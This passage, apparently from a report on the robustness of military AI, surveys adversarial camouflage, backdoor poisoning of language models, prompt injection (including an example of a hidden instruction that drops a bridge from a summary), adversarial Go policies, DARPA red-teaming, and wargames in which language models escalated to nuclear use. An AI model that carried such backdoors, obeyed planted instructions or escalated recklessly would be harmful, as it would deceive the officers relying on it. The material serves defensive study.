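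Indoor tests separate the effects of distance, angle and light more carefully. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), researchers photographed 30 printed patterns with a phone. The detector's accuracy rose from 60 to 85 per cent as the camera moved back to nine metres, and brighter light also weakened the patterns. Nine metres is very close for a drone, but the effect probably depends on how large the pattern appears in the image, and a military camera with a strong zoom can make a distant roof look near.

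Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, ran each test twice, once with a printed pattern in a room and once on a computer. The pattern kept working when they tilted it by up to 40 degrees about two axes, but failed beyond 20 degrees about the third. The printed pattern also failed when strong light overexposed the picture, while the digital version worked at every brightness. The gap was larger for colour, with the detector's accuracy at 0.14 when the researchers changed the hue in software and 0.40 when they used a coloured lamp. Success rates from edited photographs therefore poorly predict how a printed pattern will perform outdoors. Du's team found the same with the strips around the car, which worked better than the roof poster on the computer but worse on real cars.

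A pattern that hides a vehicle from a detector may also reveal it, because the pattern can itself be detected. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, pasted 24 patterns over vehicles in drone photographs. On a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms, they cut the vehicle detector's average score from 0.55 to 0.38. He then trained a second detector to find the patterns, and it scored 0.68, 24 per cent higher than the first had scored on vehicles without patterns. But it scored only 0.13 and 0.12 on two black-and-white patterns, probably because they looked so unlike the ones it had learned from.

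A garish poster on a truck would also attract the attention of any person looking at the picture. Designers can restrict themselves to plausible colours and shapes, but *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) reports that, in synthetic images, more practical textures were less effective at fooling the detector. Changing the vehicle's outline as well restored most of the lost effectiveness. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) continues this work with patterns in a fixed palette, closer to ordinary camouflage, and tests them on four newer generations of YOLO. Its introduction describes such patterns as both something friendly forces could use and a threat to them.

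### Poisoned training data

Companies train language models largely on text from the public web, which anyone can add to. Researchers used to assume that an attacker trying to poison a model would have to control a fixed share of its training text, such as 0.1 per cent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that would take roughly 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Larger models train on more text, so they seemed safer.

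*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that this assumption was wrong, at least for a simple attack. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. These documents trained the models to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared in their input.

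The attack worked on models of every size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of their training tokens, but the extra clean text did not weaken the effect. The models wrote normally without the trigger, so an ordinary test is unlikely to reveal such a backdoor unless the testers happen to use the trigger.

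The team chose gibberish because it is easy to measure during training, but it is also easy for a user to notice. A spy would prefer a model that quietly left one type of launcher out of its summaries, and the team did not try to produce anything that specific. Souly and colleagues did implant two other behaviours, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data. One made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. The other, added during fine-tuning (a later stage of training on selected examples), made models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse.

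Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. Commercial models go through extensive further training before release, and the leading ones have far more than 13 billion parameters, so 250 documents might not be enough to compromise a model on GenAI.mil. The researchers could also put the poison straight into the training data, while a real attacker would have to get it past the company's filters. Fine-tuning data may be more exposed, since companies often buy it from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate. A military truck detector is trained on a smaller and more closely guarded collection of images, so an attacker would probably need an insider.

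### Instructions hidden in text

Prompt injection requires no access to the training data, because a language model reads its instructions and any documents as one stream of text. Markers show where each part begins, but they are also tokens in that stream. The model has learned only from examples which parts to follow as instructions and which to treat as material to work on, so it may follow a cleverly worded line in a document as if it were an instruction.

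Suppose an analyst asks a model to summarise 40 captured documents, one of which contains an instruction in tiny print for any software summarising the file to leave out a certain bridge. If the model follows the instruction, the analyst gets a fluent summary without the bridge and has no reason to look for it. The damage can be worse if the model is an agent that can search databases or send messages, because the hidden instruction may make it do those things too. Hegseth's order to develop agents for battle management therefore makes this kind of attack, called prompt injection, more important than it was when models only answered questions.

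Developers can train a model to ignore instructions inside documents, or use a filter to look for them first. Both measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but neither guarantees that it will fail, and an attacker who can try many times needs only a small chance of success each time. If each attempt independently had a 1 per cent chance of working, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeded. Limiting the agent's permissions gives stronger protection. If the surrounding software requires a person's approval before sending a message, a hidden instruction cannot get one sent by deceiving the model alone. Such limits help much less in the case of the missing bridge, where the summary itself is harmful.

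### Highly skilled programs that lose to a trick

Hegseth expects newer models to be more robust as well as smarter. The board game Go is a good test of whether the two go together, because the best Go programs play far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games when KataGo ran at superhuman settings.

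The attacking program beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, by leading it into positions where it made serious blunders, even though the attacker itself played Go poorly. The same attack beat other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts could learn it and win consistently without a computer's help. This last result is the most relevant to armies, because soldiers can use a memorised trick anywhere, without access to the model or special equipment.

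Adversarial training did not remove the weakness from KataGo. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences: training the program on hand-built positions, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and changing the design of its network. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every version. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the old one. The defended programs had apparently learned to handle particular examples of the attack without learning the general idea behind it.

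Go programs should be easy to defend because the rules never change, the whole board is always visible, and engineers can generate as many practice games as their computing budget allows. A battlefield detector has to deal with new vehicles, bad light and missing information. Successful attacks on Go programs show that excellent average performance is weak evidence of robustness, though they don't prove that such a detector is fragile.

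### DARPA's search for general defences

The Pentagon's main research effort on defences was Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). Presenting the programme, DARPA (2019) gave the example of an altered stop sign that a driving system read as a 45 mph speed limit. It said that existing defences protected against specific attacks defined in advance. GARD was to develop broader defences. DARPA's web page *GARD* says that attacks required less and less knowledge of the target and were becoming stronger against countermeasures.

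Much of what GARD released was for testing defences. DARPA (2021) described Armory, a testbed where researchers can run their defences against known attacks repeatedly and in different scenarios. It uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that began outside the programme and covers misleading inputs, poisoned data, and attempts to copy a model or extract information about its training data. GARD also used a public collection of images of real printed patches, according to ExecutiveGov (2021). The programme manager hoped that such material would help researchers avoid common mistakes in evaluating their own defences. One of the worst is testing a defence only against the attack it was built for, as the Go experiments later illustrated.

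DefenseScoop (2024), citing budget documents, reported that GARD was due to wind down in fiscal year 2024 and pass its work to other parts of the department. Some tools had already gone to the CDAO. Turek, a DARPA official, said that the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both physical attacks and noise patterns. DARPA was assessing its own programme, however, and in 2024 a state-of-the-art defence could still fail against a new attack. The testing tools may prove more useful than the defences, since they let engineers find failures before an enemy does. DARPA has left it to a later programme, the red team SABER, to examine how well fielded systems withstand attacks.

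### What a wartime enemy would have

Researchers usually assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the model. Du's team defended this assumption by arguing that the target might use open-source software, or that an attacker might get hold of a copy and reverse-engineer it. The second possibility is quite likely for drones in wartime. A force that sends thousands of them over enemy territory will lose many, and each wreck may contain the detector unless the drone erases it in time. An enemy without a copy can practise on a similar model, as the Chinese team did with its aircraft, but cannot be sure that the attack will work on the real target. To get a copy of a model that runs only on guarded servers, an enemy would need a spy or a break-in.

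An attacker who uses a printed pattern to hide a truck from image-recognition software is unlikely to have laboratory conditions in the field. Mud may cover part of the pattern, the drone may come from the wrong direction, and its operator may switch to an infrared camera. Video makes hiding the truck harder still. A drone that films at 25 frames per second takes 250 pictures in ten seconds, so a pattern that hides a truck in 95 per cent of them leaves it detectable in about 12. Whether those frames are enough to identify the truck depends on how the software combines them. However, an army does not need laboratory success rates. A cheap pattern may be worth printing if it saves one truck in five.

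The attackers in the Go experiments could also play repeatedly and see every result. An enemy with a captured drone can do the same on its own training ground. Without one, it has to watch which vehicles survive, and a truck may survive because of jamming, bad weather or luck. An attacker who poisons training data is in a worse position, because he may get only one chance, years before the war, and cannot check whether the backdoor survived later training. If he relies on a trigger phrase, he must also get the model to read it at the right moment.

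Prompt injection is the easiest of these attacks to attempt. The attacker doesn't need a copy of the model or particular weather conditions, and can put the same hidden instruction in a thousand files as easily as in one. The attacker may never learn whether it worked, but has little reason not to try, since an attempt takes almost no effort.

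## Experiments on AI advice in military decisions

Many attacks on decision support do harm only if a person acts on the model's output. If a hidden instruction makes a model leave a bridge out of a summary, the omission matters only when an officer plans from that summary. Some researchers study how language models behave by putting them in charge of imaginary countries and recording what they do in a crisis. Others study how people respond to advice by giving them some that is wrong and counting how often they take it.

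### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight imaginary countries, all run by copies of the same language model, over 14 turns that each represented a day. Besides sending messages, each country could take up to three actions per turn from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base in three scenarios, which opened with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident. They ran each model ten times in each scenario, for a total of 150 simulations.

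To measure escalation, Rivera and colleagues scored every action: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for maintaining the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violent escalation and 60 for nuclear escalation. All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated by a statistically significant amount over the two weeks. In the scenario without an incident, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear actions made up 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of its choices, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took none. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training to follow instructions and avoid harm, chose nuclear actions about 7 per cent of the time. No company would sell that version as a finished product, but Rivera and colleagues note that people can remove the safety training from other models fairly easily.

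In some runs of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, escalation also rose by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no reliable way to predict when. Such jumps are arguably worse in an adviser than a high average level of escalation, because an officer can learn to discount a model that always recommends too much force, but not one that does so occasionally and for no visible reason.

Rivera's team did not compare the models with human players. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, recruited 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds and divided them into 48 teams. The teams advised an American president in a fictional crisis in which Chinese militia boats confronted a carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. They first set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. Then they learned that the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese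 casualties, and had to plan a response. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, 80 times for each set-up, by writing a discussion among six simulated advisers.

Of the 21 possible actions across the two moves, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so by this count the more capable models resembled the experts less. But the count gives every action equal weight, and GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other two models to fire at Chinese vessels and to let the AI weapon operate fully automatically.

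In the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, the president's briefing listed three priorities: protect American personnel, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation. GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included this list than when it didn't, while GPT-4o only became less likely to choose "hold fire unless fired upon". The simulated advisers also agreed with one another too readily, and describing them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A staff officer who asked one of these models for several points of view might therefore have received much the same view each time.

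The researchers told some teams of experts that the AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not, but this had no significant effect on what the teams recommended. With only about 24 teams in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that commanders will automatically use a fragile system more carefully once they are told its error rate.

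All of these models were obsolete by 2026. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer ones, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, as the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, it assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

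The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation. (Tactical nuclear weapons are those for use on the battlefield.)

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a random accident that Payne had built into the game replaced the nuclear action it had chosen with a more extreme one. Eight of the 30 options were concessions of some kind, and no model ever picked one, even when it was losing.

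GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a scenario had a deadline. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. It rarely used nuclear weapons in the open-ended games, but used them in every game with a deadline. An evaluator who had seen only the open-ended games would have called it cautious, perhaps too cautious. However, Payne wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may also have contributed to the change. He acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm percentages.

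Research of this kind is expanding. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers proliferation and arms control as well as escalation.

### How much the games prove

The researchers' own rules and prompts may produce the escalation, which is a strong objection to Payne's nuclear figures. In his game, the side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a large enough lead wins outright. The models can see the results of earlier turns, and a player who wants to win has good reason to escalate. Human players might well have done the same, but Payne didn't include any, so his games are weak evidence that models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons.

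To test whether the prompts affected their results, Rivera and colleagues changed them in seven ways for three of the models, such as removing the countries' goals, deleting their history or saying that everything was only a simulation. None of the changes significantly altered a model's average escalation score, but removing the goals significantly reduced GPT-3.5's violent and nuclear actions. The researchers accept that other prompts or further training could have made the models safer or more dangerous.

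If wording drives the results, they are weaker evidence that language models are warlike by nature. But a staff officer may then get different advice by mentioning a deadline or listing the president's priorities, without knowing that this changed the advice. An opponent who could insert text into the material the model reads, through prompt injection, might exploit the same sensitivity.

Another reply is that no government plans to let a chatbot decide. Payne agrees, writing, "No one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions." He expects models to influence such decisions through target selection and assessments of how a crisis might escalate. The games do not test that role. They record which option a model picks and how consistently, without a staff to object, a doctrine to follow or a leader who is afraid of dying. A general may reject a reckless proposal, but it takes experiments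 on people to find out whether they do reject bad advice.

### Experiments on people who receive advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or to an enemy. They practised five times with feedback and no time limit, then did ten real rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to decide.

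After each answer, most participants received a recommendation and could change their minds. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right. Participants in a control condition received no advice.

People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Random advice contradicts about half of all answers, so they switched in up to 46 per cent of the rounds where the adviser disagreed with them. Describing the adviser as well tested raised switching by less than two percentage points, and harder rounds raised it by three to four points.

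Horowitz and Kahn mainly wanted to know how reliance on AI varies with what people know about it. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. People at the bottom of the index had a 20 per cent chance of switching after advice from an algorithm. The chance rose to 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent at the top. The researchers compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this view, a short introductory course could make operators more trusting without making them better at spotting errors. The differences are modest, however, and few people were at the top of the index. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

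It is also doubtful how much of this switching was automation bias. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, barely better than a coin toss, and people who are more or less guessing have good reason to listen to an adviser.

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When an algorithm gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, the cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8 per cent of the time and the civilians about 18 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI.

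The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the gap, though they say they cannot prove it. A simpler possibility is that the cadets could more often see for themselves that the advice was wrong, since they got 77 per cent of their practice rounds right and the civilians 52 per cent. The adjustment includes practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. The civilians also took the survey in 2022, before chatbots became widespread, and fewer than half of the cadets invited by email completed it.

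Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. They report that the cadets rejected correct advice in 229 of 516 rounds, but this figure is probably too high. About half of the rounds must have contained correct advice, so the figure would mean that the cadets rejected it almost 90 per cent of the time. The researchers count anyone who keeps their answer as rejecting the advice, and the total seems to include cadets whose answer was already right.

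Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the young civilians ignored the description. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-judged trust, and in real life it often would be. In the experiment, however, the description had no connection with whether the advice was right, so the cadets were relying on an empty reassurance. Something similar could happen in a war if a system passed honest tests and an enemy then found a weakness that the testers had missed.

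Results from cadets taking an aircraft quiz for a few bonus points may not hold for serving officers in combat. Evidence on experienced officers and intelligence analysts would be more valuable, and Kahn and colleagues call for experiments with mid-career and late-career officers. Surveys they cite found that military personnel trusted AI in principle but held conservative views about how to use and supervise it. However, what people say about supervision is a poor guide to what they do when they have seven seconds to decide.

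### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot used an older kind of automation rather than a learned model, but its crews faced much the same problem as the people in the experiments. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in automatic tracking and in the system meant to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They describe a cascade of human and machine failures, in which a decision aid made an error and the organisation's established practice favoured the automated settings.

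In the easy rounds of the aircraft experiment, participants could reject bad advice by looking at the aircraft's tail. A Patriot crew had a radar display, and if it labelled an aircraft as a missile, the crew could not check the label by looking at the aircraft. The crew's situation was more like that of participants in the hardest rounds, where an important feature was completely hidden. Kahn and colleagues excluded the harder rounds when they calculated how often people followed wrong advice, because participants could not always check the answer in those rounds. The cadets' good result is therefore weak evidence about cases like the Patriot's.

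Established procedures may also require a crew to trust the machine more than they should. Kahn and colleagues would not call the result automation bias, because the mistake lies with the commanders who wrote the procedures. In that case, better training for the crew would not be enough. The experiments cannot show how much each cause contributed in 2003, but they help explain why having a person at the controls did not prevent the shootings.

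Distrust of a machine's advice can also cause deaths. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. An order always to doubt the system would not have prevented the shootdown.

### When a human check catches an error

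A reviewer needs some evidence that doesn't come from the machine. If an analyst approves a target by looking at the same image and label that the model used, with no second sensor or report, he can catch a truck labelled as a tent but not a well-made decoy. Language models can make reviewing harder. War on the Rocks warns that their articulate recommendations, with precise coordinates, may make operators too deferential. Precise coordinates look measured even if the model made them up.

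The reviewer also needs time to use the evidence. The rough figure of 72 seconds per Maven recommendation is longer than anyone had in the aircraft experiments. But comparing a silhouette with a guide takes much less work than finding the original report behind a target or asking another unit whether it can see the same vehicle. When American forces nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship, the useful check was on the source of the claim.

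Even a reviewer with evidence and time may not check a system's advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Improving a system can therefore weaken the human check on it. This complicates defence against deliberate attacks, because an enemy who waits for the right moment will be deceiving people who have seen the system work for months.

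The aircraft experiments probably make checking advice look easier than it is. Participants had to give an answer before they saw the advice, so they always had an opinion of their own to defend. An operator whose screen already shows a yellow outline around a vehicle sees the system's answer first. The experiments also did not test errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. Hiding a truck from a detector causes this kind of error, because the reviewer gets no recommendation to reject.

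None of these experiments included an opponent who tampered with the advice. In the aircraft studies, the researchers chose the wrong answers at random. Payne's games come closest, because the players could mislead each other through their announcements and past behaviour. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time. Once the moves became nuclear, it usually went further than announced, and its rivals failed to adapt. Claude and Gemini took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a guide and lost games when it suddenly escalated near a deadline. A rival could try the same on an AI adviser without touching its software, by giving it a misleading record to learn from. But the players in Payne's games were all AI models, and no person reviewed their forecasts.

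Reviewers can find it harder to catch errors that an enemy chooses than errors that occur at random. Suppose reviewers can check 80 per cent of a system's random errors and catch 90 per cent of those they check. They will stop 72 per cent of its random errors, which may be enough for a commander to rely on them. But if an enemy learns which errors they cannot check, and can cause those, the reviewers will stop none of them.

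## Field trials and red-team tests of military AI

A field trial tests a system with soldiers in real terrain and weather. In a red-team test, people also try to make it fail. Few detailed results from either are public, and most of those come from officials or companies arguing for a particular position.

### A missile recogniser and a squad of Marines

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a recent test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program performed well at finding one surface-to-surface missile viewed at a slant. Testers then switched to another sensor and had the program look for several missiles from almost directly above. Under these conditions it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but reported 90 per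 cent confidence.

Simpson worried more about the program's confidence than about its accuracy. If a program's confidence scores are sound, about 90 of every 100 answers it rates at 90 per cent are correct. In this case, only about 25 were. An operator who hid every detection rated below 80 per cent would have removed hardly any of the mistakes.

He blamed the training data. Armed forces may have many overhead images of a weapon but few from other angles, and Russian missiles are much harder to photograph than pedestrians. Developers can fill the gaps with artificial images made from real ones, but a model may then learn quirks of the artificial images that the real weapon lacks.

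The testers changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, so nobody can tell from the result which change hurt performance. Simpson's accuracy figure is also vague because it could refer to missed missiles, false alarms or both. The test is good evidence that distribution shift can ruin a military model's performance, but no opponent took part, and an enemy cannot normally choose the angle from which an American sensor observes him.

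Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells an experiment from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) in which Marines did act as opponents. The detector came from Squad X, a DARPA programme meant to alert a squad to people approaching it in a town. Marines spent six days walking around in front of the detector to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach and touch the system's robot undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, and two hid under a cardboard box, giggling loudly enough for the DARPA official in charge to hear them.

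Eight attempts are too few to show precisely how often the detector fails. Even if it had a 31 per cent chance of spotting each Marine, all eight would get past it in about one of every 20 such trials, and the Marines who moved in pairs hardly count as separate attempts. But a detector that missed two thirds of disguised intruders would still provide poor security.

The Marines also probably supplied the training data, so they would have known what the model had seen, while a real intruder would have to guess. The experiment tested the detector without the squad it was meant to help, and a sentry who heard giggling from a box would probably have investigated. It therefore does not show that an intruder could get past a defended position this way. Scharre said that the result did not reflect what AI could do by 2023.

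### Why most alerts can be false

Even a detector much more accurate than Maven was in its 2024 tests could give mostly false alerts if targets were rare.

Suppose a drone films 1,000 objects, ten of which are missile launchers. Its detector finds 90 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everything else. It will find nine launchers and wrongly flag about 50 of the other 990 objects, so only about 15 per cent of its alerts will be right. If a new camera angle reduces detection to 25 per cent and the false-alarm rate stays the same, about 5 per cent of its alerts will be right.

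| Case, with 5% false alarms per sensor | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 launchers among 1,000 objects, 90% detection | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| 10 launchers among 1,000 objects, 25% detection | 2.5 | 49.5 | 5% |
| 500 launchers among 1,000 objects, 90% detection | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 10 launchers among 1,000 objects, two independent sensors must agree | 8.1 | 2.5 | 77% |

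The case with 500 launchers resembles a test in which engineers show the detector equal numbers of launchers and other objects. The same detector's alerts would then seem almost entirely reliable. A trial that uses many targets to save time can therefore mislead its audience even if nobody cheats.

Finding all ten launchers would raise the share of correct alerts only from 15 to 17 per cent, whereas cutting false alarms from 5 to 1 per cent would raise it to 48 per cent. Requiring a second sensor to agree would raise it further, but the system would miss one more launcher on average. That benefit disappears if the same thing deceives both sensors, which is what a good decoy is designed to do.

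People can sort the true alerts from the false ones if they have time. At 72 seconds each, checking all the alerts would take about 70 minutes, long enough for a mobile launcher to drive away. An enemy could add to the work by setting out 100 decoys. If the detector flagged 90 of them as launchers, only 6 per cent of its alerts would be right, even if the enemy hid none of its real launchers.

### Trials that measure speed

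Many trials measure speed. During the African Lion exercise in Morocco in 2026, an American officer said an AI platform had helped his staff make a decision in three minutes. "Five years ago, this might have taken two or three hours," he told a reporter for CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026). A person approved the target before the artillery fired. The officer was comparing one drill with his own estimate of how long the work used to take, and he gave no figure for how often the faster process picks the wrong target.

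The Air Force was more open about errors in a 2025 test called DASH-2. According to ThreatBeat's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, which reprints part of a Breaking Defense report, software took about eight seconds to produce ten plans for striking a set of targets, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. However, not all of the software's plans would have worked. If an officer needed five minutes to check each plan, checking all ten would take 50 minutes.

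DARPA's RACER programme, which began in 2021, developed software that drives vehicles across rough country without GPS or a prepared map. HS Today's *RACER's Off-Road Autonomous Vehicles Teams Navigate Third Test* reports that the programme's teams took 12 vehicles to the Mojave Desert in March 2023 and completed more than 55 runs with nobody on board. The vehicles covered 246 miles in 24.6 hours, averaging 10 miles per hour and reaching about 25. A safety operator followed in another vehicle.

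Even if no run had failed, 55 runs could only rule out a failure rate above about 5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1 per cent would take about 300 runs without a failure. Both figures assume that future runs resemble the test runs, and an enemy would try to make them differ.

An autonomous vehicle that stops during a desert trial may have a broken axle, or its software may have mistaken a bush for a rock. More training data might correct the software error but would not repair the axle. A software error can also break the axle, for example by steering the vehicle into a ditch. Total distance and speed do not distinguish these cases, so investigators need the recorded sensor data as well as the vehicle itself.

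*Autonomous "Grand Challenge" program from DARPA reaching endpoint* (Daigle, 2026) reports that by RACER's final experiments in late 2025, its software could drive vehicles across difficult terrain without human help. The software can run on any vehicle with suitable sensors, which makes it easy to spread. But if armies install it widely, many kinds of vehicle could share the same flaw.

Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA's RACER Program Crosses Finish Line* explains that the software also slows down or changes its path when it detects something unusual, such as an awkwardly parked vehicle or warning cones. This is sensible, and it partly addresses the complaint about the missile recogniser, which reported high confidence in unfamiliar conditions. But an enemy might be able to delay a supply column by leaving strange objects along its route, even if the software identified them all correctly.

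### SABER's plan for attacking whole systems

DARPA's red-team programme SABER is meant to measure the battlefield risks that the agency calls largely unknown. The programme's call for bids, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), treats the laboratory success rates of attacks on AI systems as an upper bound on their success in the field.

An enemy who combines several techniques may exceed the upper bound for any one of them. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages SABER, focuses mainly on such combinations in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). He also told SIGNAL Media, in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, that earlier work was "overly focused on the model". In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) similarly argue that civilian red teams tend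 to look for flaws in a single model and overlook how it interacts with its users and surroundings.

A drone's detector depends on more than the model. Sensors collect data, computers store and sort it, engineers train a model on it, and another system sends that model to the drone, where the model processes live video. In slides for prospective bidders, Bastian (2025) marks eight places where an attacker could interfere. For example, the attacker could arrange objects on the ground so that the sensors collect misleading training data, break into the database, change the model's parameters or disrupt the live video.

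SABER's red team may use physical objects, deceptive inputs, cyberattacks and electronic warfare (including jamming and false signals), alone or in combination. For example, hackers might copy a model from a server so that colleagues can use it to design a pattern, print the pattern on glare-resistant material and lay it beside a road. Another method in DARPA's call is to poison a model so that it performs badly in one particular environment but still does well on test ranges, so trials held only on those ranges would miss the flaw.

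In SABER, the red team must attack a vehicle through its AI. It may make the vehicle turn by corrupting the model's input, but it may not take over the steering directly. This rule separates weaknesses in the AI from ordinary weaknesses in the vehicle's electronics. A real enemy would exploit whichever was easier, so a vehicle that does well in SABER might still be easy to stop.

The programme plans one exercise on the ground and one in the air:

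| | Ground exercise | Air exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System | Off-road autonomous vehicle | Autonomous drone with rotors |
| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal imaging, GPS, radar, lidar (laser ranging) and vegetation sensing | Cameras and possibly thermal imaging |
| Movement | Fairly predictable paths | Approach from any direction |
| What the red team tries to reduce | Average speed | Share of reconnaissance or strike missions completed |

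The ground vehicle probably comes from RACER. A bidder assumed so in a question printed in DARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), and DARPA did not correct the assumption, replying only that the red team would have to consider several sensors at once. Multiple sensors should make the vehicle harder to deceive than the systems in most patch experiments, since a printed pattern that fools a camera has no obvious effect on a laser that measures distance.

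DARPA will vary how much the attackers know about the model. With white-box access they know everything about it, including its parameters, and with gray-box access they know part of it. Black-box access normally means that they can try inputs and observe the outputs but cannot look inside. In the hidden-box case they cannot try inputs or observe outputs either. Comparing the four would show how much capturing a drone would help an enemy. If attacks worked almost as well without access, guarding the model would do little good. Erasing a lost drone's memory would be a strong defence if attacks worked only with full access.

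The red team normally has to gain its own access. DARPA does not promise it passwords, planted backdoors or advance copies of the parameters, and does not guarantee that the defenders will train on poisoned data. These conditions are harder for attackers and more realistic than those in the laboratory, but attackers who receive "general information" about a vehicle before the exercise may still know more than an enemy would at the start of a war. DARPA also plans to examine how much stealth matters.

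SABER excludes generative AI, including language models, so its results will not cover prompt injection in Maven or in the office agents that Hegseth ordered. The systems it tests will probably operate alone, not in swarms. Improving those systems is also outside the programme's scope, though the red team will share its findings with their developers.

Bastian's slides overstate slightly in claiming that operational red-teaming of AI "does not exist". In late 2023 American, British and Australian teams tested robotic ground vehicles in South Australia in a trial called TORVICE, where Australian scientists simulated electronic, optical and navigation attacks on them. A Pentagon official called this "rigorous red teaming" (Cooper, 2024, *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial*). But the announcement gave no results, and jamming a vehicle's navigation does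 not necessarily test its AI. SABER would be new in combining such attacks with methods aimed at the model and in repeating them over many months.

### How SABER keeps score

DARPA measures the red team's effectiveness with one formula:

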